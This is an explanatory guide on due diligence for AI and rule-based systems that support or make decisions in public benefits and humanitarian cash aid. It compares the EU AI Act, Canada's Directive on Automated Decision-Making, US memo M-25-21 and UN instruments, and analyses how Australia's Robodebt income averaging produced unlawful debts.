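# Due diligence for AI systems that support or make decisions in high-stakes public services

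## What is being checked, and what due diligence means

Governments and aid agencies use software to help decide who receives benefits, cash aid, medical cover or legal protection, and in some cases the software decides alone. Due diligence on such a system is the continuing work of finding, preventing, correcting and accounting for the harm it may do, before and during its use. This work falls mainly to the deployer, the agency that uses the system, which is often not the supplier that built it. It protects the affected persons, meaning everyone whose case the system influences, including people who never use it and may not know it exists. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the Council's working group on business, lists health, education, welfare, policing and the courts among the areas in which States now buy and use AI.

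### Three kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed rules to every record in the same way. Officials write the rules, and a programmer turns them into code. Nigeria's Rapid Response Register, used to pay emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic, applied automated benchmarks such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account. The UN Human Rights Council reports that these benchmarks may have excluded people from the programme. Very poor people are the most likely to have neither, so such rules can exclude the people the money was meant for even when the code runs as intended.

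A statistical score is based on past cases. Suppose a benefits office wants to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. Its supplier fits a model to several years of closed investigations and their recorded outcomes, to find which combinations of facts (length of claim, changes of address, household size) were associated with a finding of fraud. The model gives each new claim a score from 0 to 1, say 0.83, and claims above a threshold set by the office go to an investigator. People chose which past outcomes to treat as the truth and where to set the threshold, but neither choice is visible in the score. If earlier investigators looked mostly at one district, the records hold more proven fraud from that district, and the model may well score its residents higher. *Harnessing the potential of artificial intelligence for humanitarian action* (2022) describes the same mechanism in policing,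 where models trained on incomplete or racially biased police records reproduce those faults in their forecasts.

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a passage word by word. Given a case file and an instruction, it can write a summary and recommend an outcome. A disability-benefit office might use one to go through forty pages of medical letters and suggest whether the claimant qualifies. The output is fluent whether or not it is right. To find out that the summary omits a consultant's letter, the official has to read the whole file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. The recommendation may also change with the wording of the instruction, or when the supplier switches to a newer model.

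Whether fixed rules count as AI depends on the definition. The definition adopted in the UN Human Rights Council report covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, which a list of conditions hardly does. The same report nonetheless treats the Nigerian benchmarks as a case of AI in use. The distinction makes no difference to a household missing from the register, but it can matter a great deal in law, because a statute that defines AI narrowly leaves rule-based systems outside its safeguards.

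### From decision support to automated decision

A decision-support system produces a score, flag, summary or recommendation that a person uses in deciding a case. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Many designs fall along a range between simple support and full automation. Software may only organize a file or flag it for a closer look, or it may recommend an outcome that an official confirms or rejects. In some designs, the outcome takes effect on a set date unless an official intervenes. This is close to full automation, in which the software itself stops a payment and sends the letter.

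These labels describe a design, and daily practice can depart from it. An official who receives sixty recommendations in an eight-hour day has, on average, at most eight minutes for each. Suppose she rejects one in three hundred. Her override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that she rejects, may be low because the recommendations are good or because she has stopped judging them. In the second case, the decisions are in effect automated, even though she signs them. The agency cannot distinguish the two cases from the override rate alone, so it needs other evidence, such as how long officials spend on a file or what they do with a recommendation that is known to be wrong.

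*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a study of States' legal duties over civilian and military AI, warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it. It also warns of a "moral buffer", where people shift responsibility for an outcome on to the system. The UN Human Rights Council says some automated decisions are undesirable even when a human oversees them.

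### Where "due diligence" comes from

In commerce, due diligence is the checking a buyer does before signing a deal. A company planning a takeover examines the other company's accounts, contracts, tax affairs and possible lawsuits to learn what it would be paying for. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale describe this as a process for managing risks to the business itself in *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles on Business*. Most of the work in a takeover is finished by the time the deal closes.

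Lawyers also use "due diligence" for a standard of behaviour. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale trace it to Roman law, under which a person was liable for accidental harm to others if he fell short of the conduct expected of a *diligens paterfamilias*, a prudent head of a household. International law adopted the idea, mainly to define a State's duties regarding harm that others do. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, between the United Kingdom and Albania, the International Court of Justice held that a State must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other States. Coco and Dias explain that "knowingly" includes what the State should have known. The State must take reasonable steps within its capacity, but it does not have to guarantee the result.

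Coco and Dias argue that a State that allows an AI system to be used in situations it was not trained for should have known that harm could follow, because the risk of failure in such situations is well documented. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights took a similar position in a June 2026 report. According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the High Commissioner found that States can no longer credibly plead ignorance of risks such as algorithmic bias and automation-driven errors.

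In work on technology, the dominant meaning of due diligence now comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under them, a company should identify the harm it may do to people's rights, prevent or mitigate that harm, track whether its measures work, and account for its actions. A company that has caused or contributed to harm must also help to remedy it. An agency with a new eligibility system would roughly work out whom the system might wrongly refuse, change or drop the design, count the wrongful refusals once the system is running, publish the count, and compensate the people wrongly refused. The Principles define severity by the scale and scope of a harm and by whether anyone can undo it. They also require due diligence to continue for as long as the activity does, because the risks change. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy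 countries, has since set out much the same sequence in six steps for companies that develop or use AI.

The Principles set out due diligence mainly for companies, but they are also relevant to public agencies. A State keeps its human rights obligations when it contracts out a service, and the UN Human Rights Council applies the due diligence process to whatever States procure, including AI. For UN bodies, which are neither States nor companies, UNHCR's *Human rights due diligence* page lists guidance from the UN Secretary-General on applying the process to their own use of digital technology.

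Bonnitcha and McCorquodale object that the Principles shift between two meanings of due diligence, the buyer's process and the legal standard. They argue that this leaves it unclear whether a company that took every care must still remedy the harm it caused. John Ruggie, who developed the Principles for the UN, and his legal adviser John Sherman deny any confusion. In a reply with the same title, *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles on Business*, Ruggie and Sherman (2017) say that they meant a search for risks to people over the entire life of a project. They argue that a company's responsibility rests on a social norm and that the history of State-based law is irrelevant.

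That answer may work for companies, but it cannot work for a ministry, because a ministry is part of the State and subject to the law that Ruggie and Sherman set aside. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale note that when a State itself violates someone's rights, the care it took is not normally relevant to whether it broke the law. So an agency that violates a family's rights by cutting off its income has normally still broken the law, even if it tested the system thoroughly beforehand.

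Due diligence here means searching for harm to people, starting before a system is bought and continuing for as long as it runs. The check at purchase is one part of that search. The UN Human Rights Council finds that analysis of harm from States' own systems has mostly come after the harm occurred. Its example is the Netherlands, which set up a public register of government algorithms and a rights impact assessment after its experience with System Risk Indication, a tool for detecting benefit fraud.

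### Why public services are a special case

The UN Human Rights Council points out that people usually cannot choose another provider of public services, and it considers that some of the harm can be particularly severe for this reason. Someone who distrusts a bank's software can try another bank, but usually only one office pays disability benefit, so a claimant it refuses has nowhere else to apply. An agency with a faulty system therefore keeps its claimants and misses the warning that a business would get from losing customers. Wrongful refusals may even reduce the agency's spending.

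Software can also repeat one error across many cases. An official who misreads a rule gets her own cases wrong, but software with the same misreading applies it to every claimant it handles. García Salamanca lists this as one of the features of AI that the High Commissioner singles out, explaining that automated decisions can quickly reach entire populations and that small error rates spread with them. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, another summary of the June 2026 report, adds that automation makes errors progressively harder to detect and correct.

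One advantage of scale is that a single correction to a faulty rule fixes every later case, which retraining a thousand officials is unlikely to achieve. But someone has to find the fault first, and the people already refused stay refused until the agency reopens their files.

Complaints can reveal harm caused by an AI system, but a small number of complaints is weak evidence that the system works, because the people harmed are often badly placed to complain. An appeal takes time, literacy, a working phone and sometimes a lawyer, and it helps to know that a system had a part in the decision. A household that has just lost its income is short of most of these.

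### What differs in humanitarian work

Aid agencies use similar systems in worse conditions. *Harnessing the potential of artificial intelligence for humanitarian action* describes poor internet connections in remote areas, a scarcity of good data in armed conflicts, and incomplete, overlapping datasets from different organisations in which outdated entries carry errors forward. Displacement quickly makes records outdated. For example, a family might flee, split between two camps and take in a cousin's children, and within a month its address, size and needs no longer match the register. If both halves of the family registered on arrival, this can look like a fraudulent double claim, and agencies that share data can pass the suspicion on to one another. In a conflict, the records may also put people in danger if a list of who fled from where reaches an armed group.

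Redress is also weaker in humanitarian settings. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that the general AI frameworks were not designed for places where people have few ways to seek redress and cannot see which systems influence decisions about them. They also argue that even the best-run agency cannot verify its own claims, and that suppliers do not make the workings of their systems fully visible. Their briefing is the first part of an assurance framework, so they have a stake in finding a gap, but the obstacles they name do not depend on the remedy they propose. UN agencies generally have immunity from suit in national courts, and a court that could hear a case may be across a front line, so people can often complain only to the agency that made the mistake.

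### An example: cash aid for 100,000 households

Suppose an agency pays monthly cash aid to 100,000 households. Of these, 2,000 no longer qualify because they have moved away, found steady work or registered twice, but the agency cannot tell from its register which ones. It buys a system that checks the register every month and flags households for suspension. A caseworker reviews each flag and decides whether to suspend the payments.

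Any of the three kinds of system could do the flagging. A fixed rule might flag every household that has not collected its money for two months. A statistical score might rank households by how closely they resemble past cases that turned out to be ineligible. A language model might read the field officers' notes and recommend a suspension, with reasons. The system is designed as decision support, but if caseworkers come to approve every suspension it suggests, suspension is in effect automated.

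Caseworkers see only the flagged households, so their review can correct a wrong flag but cannot catch an ineligible household that the system missed. There are also 49 households that qualify for every one that does not. A real agency would not know the figure of 2,000 and would have to estimate it, for instance by thoroughly investigating a random sample of households. The two possible mistakes also cause different harms. Paying a household that no longer qualifies uses money the agency could have spent on another, while a family suspended by mistake may go without food until someone corrects the error.

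## Which frameworks require checks, and which systems they cover

Before an agency uses software to flag households for suspension, it has to find out which rules require it to check the software first. That depends on where the agency works, whether it is part of a State, and how much the software contributes to each decision. Most of the rules bind only public bodies, and some bind only those who choose to adopt them.

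The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a law for suppliers and users of AI. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, instruct each country's own federal agencies. The United Kingdom and Australia have given similar instructions to their own government agencies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 States that is separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty. UN bodies have guidance from the Secretary-General and a model AI policy, and in June 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights reported on States' existing duties. Aid organisations can also use SAFE AI, a voluntary framework that CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory published in May 2026.

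| Framework | Issuer | Whom it binds | Legal force | Date | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU, and those elsewhere whose output reaches the EU | Statute, with fines | 2 December 2027 for benefits systems; 2 August 2030 for unchanged public-authority systems already in service | A purpose on the Act's high-risk list |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Treasury Board of Canada | About 97 federal institutions | Internal government rule | Systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020 | Full or partial automation of an administrative decision |
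| M-25-21 | US Office of Management and Budget | US federal agencies | Internal government rule | April 2025, with a year to adopt minimum practices | Output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
| Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | States that ratify it | Treaty | Open for signature since September 2024; needs five ratifications, three by Council members | AI activities that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
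| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | UK government | Central government departments | Internal government rule | Mandatory since 2024 | Significant influence on decisions about the public, or direct contact with the public |
| Policy for the responsible use of AI in government | Australia's Digital Transformation Agency | Federal agencies | Internal government rule | Version 2 since December 2025 | Defined kinds of use, such as material influence on administrative decisions |
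| Guidance on human rights due diligence for digital technology | UN Secretary-General | UN bodies | Internal guidance | 2024 | Use of digital technology, including AI |
| Model AI policy | UN system | UN bodies that adopt it | Template | Set by each body | Set by each body |
| Report on States' duties | UN High Commissioner for Human Rights | Nobody directly | Interpretation of binding treaties | June 2026 | State use or regulation of digital technology |
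| SAFE AI | CDAC Network and partners | Organisations that adopt it | Voluntary | May 2026 | Use of AI in humanitarian work, in three tiers |

### Public benefits in the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's safeguards apply only to high-risk systems. A system can fall into this category through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, policing, border control and public benefits. Point 5(a) covers AI intended for use by public authorities, or by others acting on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", including healthcare. It also covers AI intended to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such help. Other entries cover AI that assists with asylum applications and AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency.

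The Act does not define "essential". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) rely on the Act's preamble, which refers to services that people need to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living. Under the draft, sickness, unemployment and housing benefits, social housing and childcare qualify, but tax remission does not. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, so its examples may still change, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

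An agency may use a high-risk system if both the agency and the supplier meet the Act's requirements. These cover accuracy, data, human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. The Act bans a few uses outright, including some forms of social scoring, and most of those bans have applied since February 2025.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The consolidated text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines intended purpose as the use the supplier intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

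A high-risk system remains high-risk even if it only supports decisions and a person reviews its output. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for, and it treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the high-risk label. One of its examples is a tool that searches benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to a case handler, who alone decides whether there was fraud. The tool is still high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

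The Commission considers a chatbot high-risk if case handlers ask it legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits, because its answers shape their decision. It would exempt a chatbot that handlers ask for facts on file, such as the applicant's age, provided that the chatbot does not evaluate the facts and the handler reviews them. Software that only works out which office should handle an application is not on the list of high-risk uses.

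### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can still avoid the high-risk label if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. The European Commission wants all four read narrowly, in light of the Act's general requirement that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome.

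In a benefits office, software that turns scanned letters into searchable text performs a procedural task. A program that tidies the wording of a finished decision improves completed work, unless it proposes a different decision. An office could also run software over last year's eligibility decisions to find departures from its usual practice, as long as a person properly reviews any discrepancy and the software proposes nothing on live cases. Software that finds the relevant legal provisions for a case handler does preparatory work, but according to the Commission, recommending an outcome goes beyond preparation because a specific recommendation plays a decisive role.

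Duplicate detection, which matters to aid agencies, is harder to classify. The Act's preamble gives it as an example of a narrow procedural task. The exemption clearly fits a tool that marks two identical copies of one form, but fits much less well if the tool infers from similar names and ages that two families are the same household and puts both on a suspension list. The Commission assesses connected components as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision, so a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk label by splitting a scoring system into modules that each look procedural.

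The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Merely sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling. Scoring how likely a claimant is to be committing fraud almost certainly is, so the exemption does not apply to the kind of system that benefits agencies use to choose whom to investigate.

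The weak point is that the supplier assesses its own system. If it finds that one of the four conditions applies, nobody separately examines whether the system is risky. The supplier must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept the registration duty but cut items from the public entry, including the short summary of the supplier's grounds for treating the system as not high-risk. An agency considering an exempt product should therefore ask the supplier for the full assessment.

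### When the EU duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including benefits systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

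Article 111(2) sets separate rules for systems already in service. In general, the Act's high-risk duties apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the start date. However, suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed. That deadline was already in the 2024 Act, although summaries of the 2026 Regulation can make it look like a new postponement for government.

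The Regulation changed which systems count as old by moving the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the original timetable, for example, a benefits system that a ministry launched in October 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now the ministry would have until August 2030, or less time if someone significantly alters the system's design before then.

The grace period applies to all units of the same system design. According to the EU Regulation's preamble, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, others can go into service later without new obligations. A supplier could therefore sell a fraud-scoring product to one ministry in 2027 and the same unchanged product to others in 2029, and the 2030 deadline would apply to all of them. That deadline refers only to systems intended for public authorities, whereas point 5(a) also covers systems intended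 for those acting on their behalf. The wording leaves room for a contractor to argue that an unchanged system built solely for its own use has no deadline, although that would be an odd result and a court may well reject it.

### Canada's points and levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in operation for much longer. The government launched it in March 2019 and has required new systems to comply since April 2020. It was last amended on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive is an internal rule that binds federal departments but not provincial governments. It covers about 97 institutions, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority, is exempt because of its founding statute. Older systems come under the directive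 once a department significantly modifies them, for example by applying them to a different group of people.

The directive applies whenever a system makes or supports an administrative decision, which is any decision that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It has no list of high-risk uses. It covers support at any stage, so a system is within scope even if it only summarises a client's information for the officer deciding on eligibility, or only estimates the probability of fraud. A pilot is covered if its output affects any real clients, but a laboratory test is not.

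Canada's directive also covers simple sets of rules that are not AI if they replace or assist human judgement. It exempts rules that come straight from legislation and need no interpretation, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive would probably have covered the asset benchmarks in Nigeria's emergency cash register if a Canadian department had used them, because someone had to judge that owning a phone was a sign of lesser need. The EU's definition of AI, which depends on whether a system makes inferences, could well exclude them.

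Once a system is in scope, the department completes a questionnaire that sorts it into one of four impact levels. The current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
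| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more), it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. It then divides the risk score, after any deduction, by 169 to get a percentage. A result of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

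If a system that recommends suspending payments scores 95 of 169 risk points, or 56%, it is at Level III. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. One mitigation point can therefore decide the level. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. The same text requires approval from the head of the department at Level III and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that outside experts review systems at Levels II to IV.

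The weights deserve some scepticism because questions about data carry more points than questions about impact on people. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would be at Level II unless it scored about 26 more points elsewhere. It would probably score some of these, since a system with severe effects on people usually handles personal data too. But two systems that can do the same harm may end up at different levels because one uses more sensitive or messier data.

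The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who do not know the answer to a question in the questionnaire to choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because a department should get no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. It is a problem for risk questions, because the less a department knows about a supplier's algorithm, the lower its risk score. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and must publish the final version, which gives outsiders a chance to notice the gaps.

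### The American "principal basis" test

M-25-21, a memorandum of April 2025, is narrower. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to critical government services. Agencies must also presume that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain listed purposes, such as decisions on federal benefits, but they can rebut the presumption in writing. They had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, such as testing before use and monitoring afterwards. A senior official in each agency can waive these practices.

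The "principal basis" test is hard to apply because most decisions have more than one basis. Suppose a score selects 3,000 households for review, and a caseworker reads each file before deciding whether to stop the payments. The score is the principal basis for choosing whom to review. An agency could argue that the caseworker's reading is the principal basis for each suspension, and that review alone has no significant effect. That argument is hard to believe if the caseworker approves nearly every flag. Under the memorandum, human oversight does not automatically exempt a system, but the word "principal" still gives an agency more room to argue than Canada's test, under which any contribution to the decision is enough.

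The memorandum also leaves out much of American welfare because it does not bind state governments. States do most of the daily work of deciding who gets food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

### Treaties, UN instruments and other governments' rules

The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty between States, and each party implements it through its own law or other measures. It applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. States must also address the risks that other private actors' systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have more freedom in how they do so. The convention has no list of high-risk uses. The Council's HUDERIA method, a non-binding procedure for assessing risk, has assessors judge how grave a possible harm is, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible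 and how likely it is. This approach resembles the UN Guiding Principles' definition of severity. It suits unusual systems better than a list does, but it also leaves more to the judgment of the assessor, who may work for the agency that wants the system.

The High Commissioner's report of June 2026 does not bind States, although the human rights treaties it interprets do. The report will probably be used mainly in disputes about fault. Because the High Commissioner rejects ignorance as an excuse, a ministry that ran no checks will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. This matters most in countries with no AI statute or government directive, where a claimant who was wrongly refused may have only general human rights law to rely on.

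The Secretary-General's guidance applies human rights due diligence to digital technology in the UN's own operations, and the model policy gives each UN body a text to adapt. Both are internal instruments, and families cannot normally enforce them in a national court because the UN has immunity. Any humanitarian organisation can use SAFE AI, the framework introduced in McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve's briefing. It sorts uses into three tiers so that an agency can check the riskier ones more thoroughly, but organisations are not legally required to carry out the checks.

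The British standard requires departments to publish a record of their algorithmic tools. A record helps outsiders find a system and ask about it, but publishing one is much less demanding than assessing harm before launch. The second version of Australia's policy goes further by requiring federal agencies to assess the impact of certain uses of AI, including those that materially influence administrative decisions.

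### The cash-aid system under four frameworks

If a ministry in an EU country runs the system that flags some of 100,000 households for suspension of payments, the system falls within point 5(a), even with a caseworker's review. A statistical score that compares households with past ineligible cases profiles people, so the exemption is not available. A language model that reads field notes and recommends suspension does more than preparatory work, so it is also high-risk.

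The fixed rule flags any household that has not collected its money for two months. It may not be AI under the Act, since officials wrote it and the software only applies it. The boundary is not entirely clear, because a 2026 European Union list of AI types for the bodies that certify products includes "expert and knowledge-based systems", so some hand-written logic does count. But a rule with a single condition looks too simple to qualify.

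Under the Canadian directive, a federal department would have to assess all three versions. The fixed rule would be exempt only if legislation itself set the two-month limit. Households living abroad would also be covered, because the Government of Canada extends the directive's protection to non-Canadians outside the country. An American federal agency would probably have to treat the system as high-impact if caseworkers approved most flags without much inquiry, but it could contest that label if caseworkers investigated each household from scratch.

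Under EU rules, the answer changes if an aid organisation runs the same software. The draft guidelines say that a private body acts on behalf of a public authority when the authority delegates an activity to it or asks for its support in specific cases. It does not when it acts on its own account, either voluntarily or to meet its own legal duty. For example, the European Commission says that an accounting firm is not acting for the police when it uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering.

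By the same reasoning, point 5(a) covers a charity that a ministry has hired to run the ministry's cash programme, but it seems not to cover one that distributes its own donors' money by its own criteria, even if the software, the caseworkers and the families paid are the same. The Commission also counts some private bodies as public authorities, but only if they perform a public service and hold powers that ordinary private bodies lack, and few charities meet both conditions.

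Grant-funded programmes are hard to classify. Suppose an EU country's development ministry pays for most of a charity's cash programme, approves the eligibility criteria and receives monthly reports, but the charity designed the programme and would call it its own. The ministry has considerable control but has not clearly delegated anything. The draft's test depends on delegation and requests for support, and funding alone does not settle whether either occurred. A careful charity would clarify this in the grant agreement or treat the system as high-risk.

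The AI Act still covers the charity if it falls outside point 5(a), because the Act applies to deployers established in the EU. The Act's bans apply, as does its duty to support staff in learning about AI, but the main safeguards for high-risk systems would not apply through the benefits entry. The Council of Europe's convention would apply to the charity only through whatever measures its State had chosen for private actors. SAFE AI is the framework made for the charity's situation, but it applies only if the charity decides to adopt it.

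The Act's specific exemption for international organisations concerns cooperation on law enforcement and justice, so it does not cover a UN agency's cash aid. But the Act may not apply if the agency uses the system in a refugee camp outside Europe, and even in Europe the agency's legal immunity would make the Act hard to enforce. In practice, the families would depend on the Secretary-General's guidance and any AI policy the agency had adopted.

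## Assessing purpose, legal basis and likely harm before building or buying

Once an agency knows which rules apply to a proposed system, it still has to decide whether to have the system at all. An impact assessment records, before a system is used, whom it may harm, how badly, and what the agency will do about it. The best time to do one is before the agency signs a contract or announces any savings, because afterwards the assessors will be under pressure to approve something their employer has already paid for.

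### The questions and their order

An assessment starts by stating the decision at issue. In the cash-aid example, a team could write, "Each month we must decide whose payments to stop, and we do not know who has moved away, found work or registered twice." The statement "We need AI to detect fraud" does not describe a decision. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), the main SAFE AI document, similarly says that a team that cannot state its problem without mentioning AI is not ready to proceed. It warns that most badly defined projects began with the technology, after a donor's hint or a supplier's pitch, and that someone found a problem to fit it later.

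The next step is to identify the law or mandate that permits the decision. A ministry must find the provision that lets it suspend a payment, the facts it makes relevant, and any steps required first, such as giving notice. An aid agency may have no statute to consult, but it has a mandate, agreements with donors, and the terms on which families gave it their data. McElhinney and colleagues treat training a model on records collected for delivering aid as a new use, which the agency must disclose to the people concerned.

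The team then has to write down what the software measures or predicts, which is often narrower than its name suggests. A rule that flags households that have not collected their cash for two months measures uncollected cash. A score trained on past suspensions predicts which households resemble those that caseworkers suspended before, including any suspended wrongly. Both are only proxies for eligibility, which is what the service needs to determine. Some people fail to collect money because they are ill or the road is blocked, and they may need it more than their neighbours do.

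To judge the likely harm, the agency can use the severity tests in the UN Guiding Principles, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) applies to technology in its draft *UN Secretary-General’s Guidance on Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2023). Likelihood matters only for ranking harms that are equally severe. The draft also covers whether delay makes a harm harder to put right, which matters a great deal for cash aid. An agency can pay back two missed instalments in a day, but a family that sold its sewing machine to buy food in the meantime has also lost its livelihood.

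The last question is whether a simpler method would do. The agency could ask households at the distribution point whether their circumstances have changed, search the register for repeated identity numbers, and telephone anyone who misses two payments. This takes staff time, but it gives the agency facts about a particular household, whereas a score only indicates how closely that household resembles others. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) asks teams for evidence that AI will bring the expected benefit in their own setting, rather than a supplier's claims or results from elsewhere.

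A simple method can still be a bad one. The calculation at the centre of Australia's Robodebt scheme needed only division and subtraction.

### Robodebt: how averaging created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The department took a person's annual employment income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded the money back.

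Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to someone with no earnings and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. Her job then ends, and she earns nothing from January to June. She reports this correctly and receives $500 a fortnight, or $6,500 in all, which is the full amount she is entitled to.

| | July to December | January to June |
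|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $0 | $500 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |

Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. On earnings of $1,000, the benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50. The calculation therefore wrongly finds that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and gives her a debt of $5,850 when she owes nothing.

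Averaging does no harm if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also give the right total when earnings vary a little. Someone on the same benefit all year who earns $300 one fortnight and $500 the next should lose $100 and then $200, and averaging takes $150 twice. The method fails badly for people who move between work and benefits during the year, as many people who claim unemployment benefits do. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it also fails for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that the department could not possibly have done it.

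The department lacked evidence, so it left people to provide their own. The woman in the example could have cleared herself with payslips, but the department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed records from employers they had left years before.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), puts the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, partly by cutting their later benefits and taking their tax refunds. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

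### The advice that Cabinet did not see

The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging. In 2021 the Federal Court declared such decisions invalid, subject to some conditions, according to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. Ministers had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021 and a further one of up to A$548.5 million in June 2026.

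Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that the law required officials to consider what a person had actually earned or received each fortnight. A policy adviser added that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015, officials advised two ministers in writing that the proposal would need new legislation. But by 3 March, the version for Cabinet did not mention averaging. It said that no new legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

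Some staff who worked on the proposal also had doubts. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. A director shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them.

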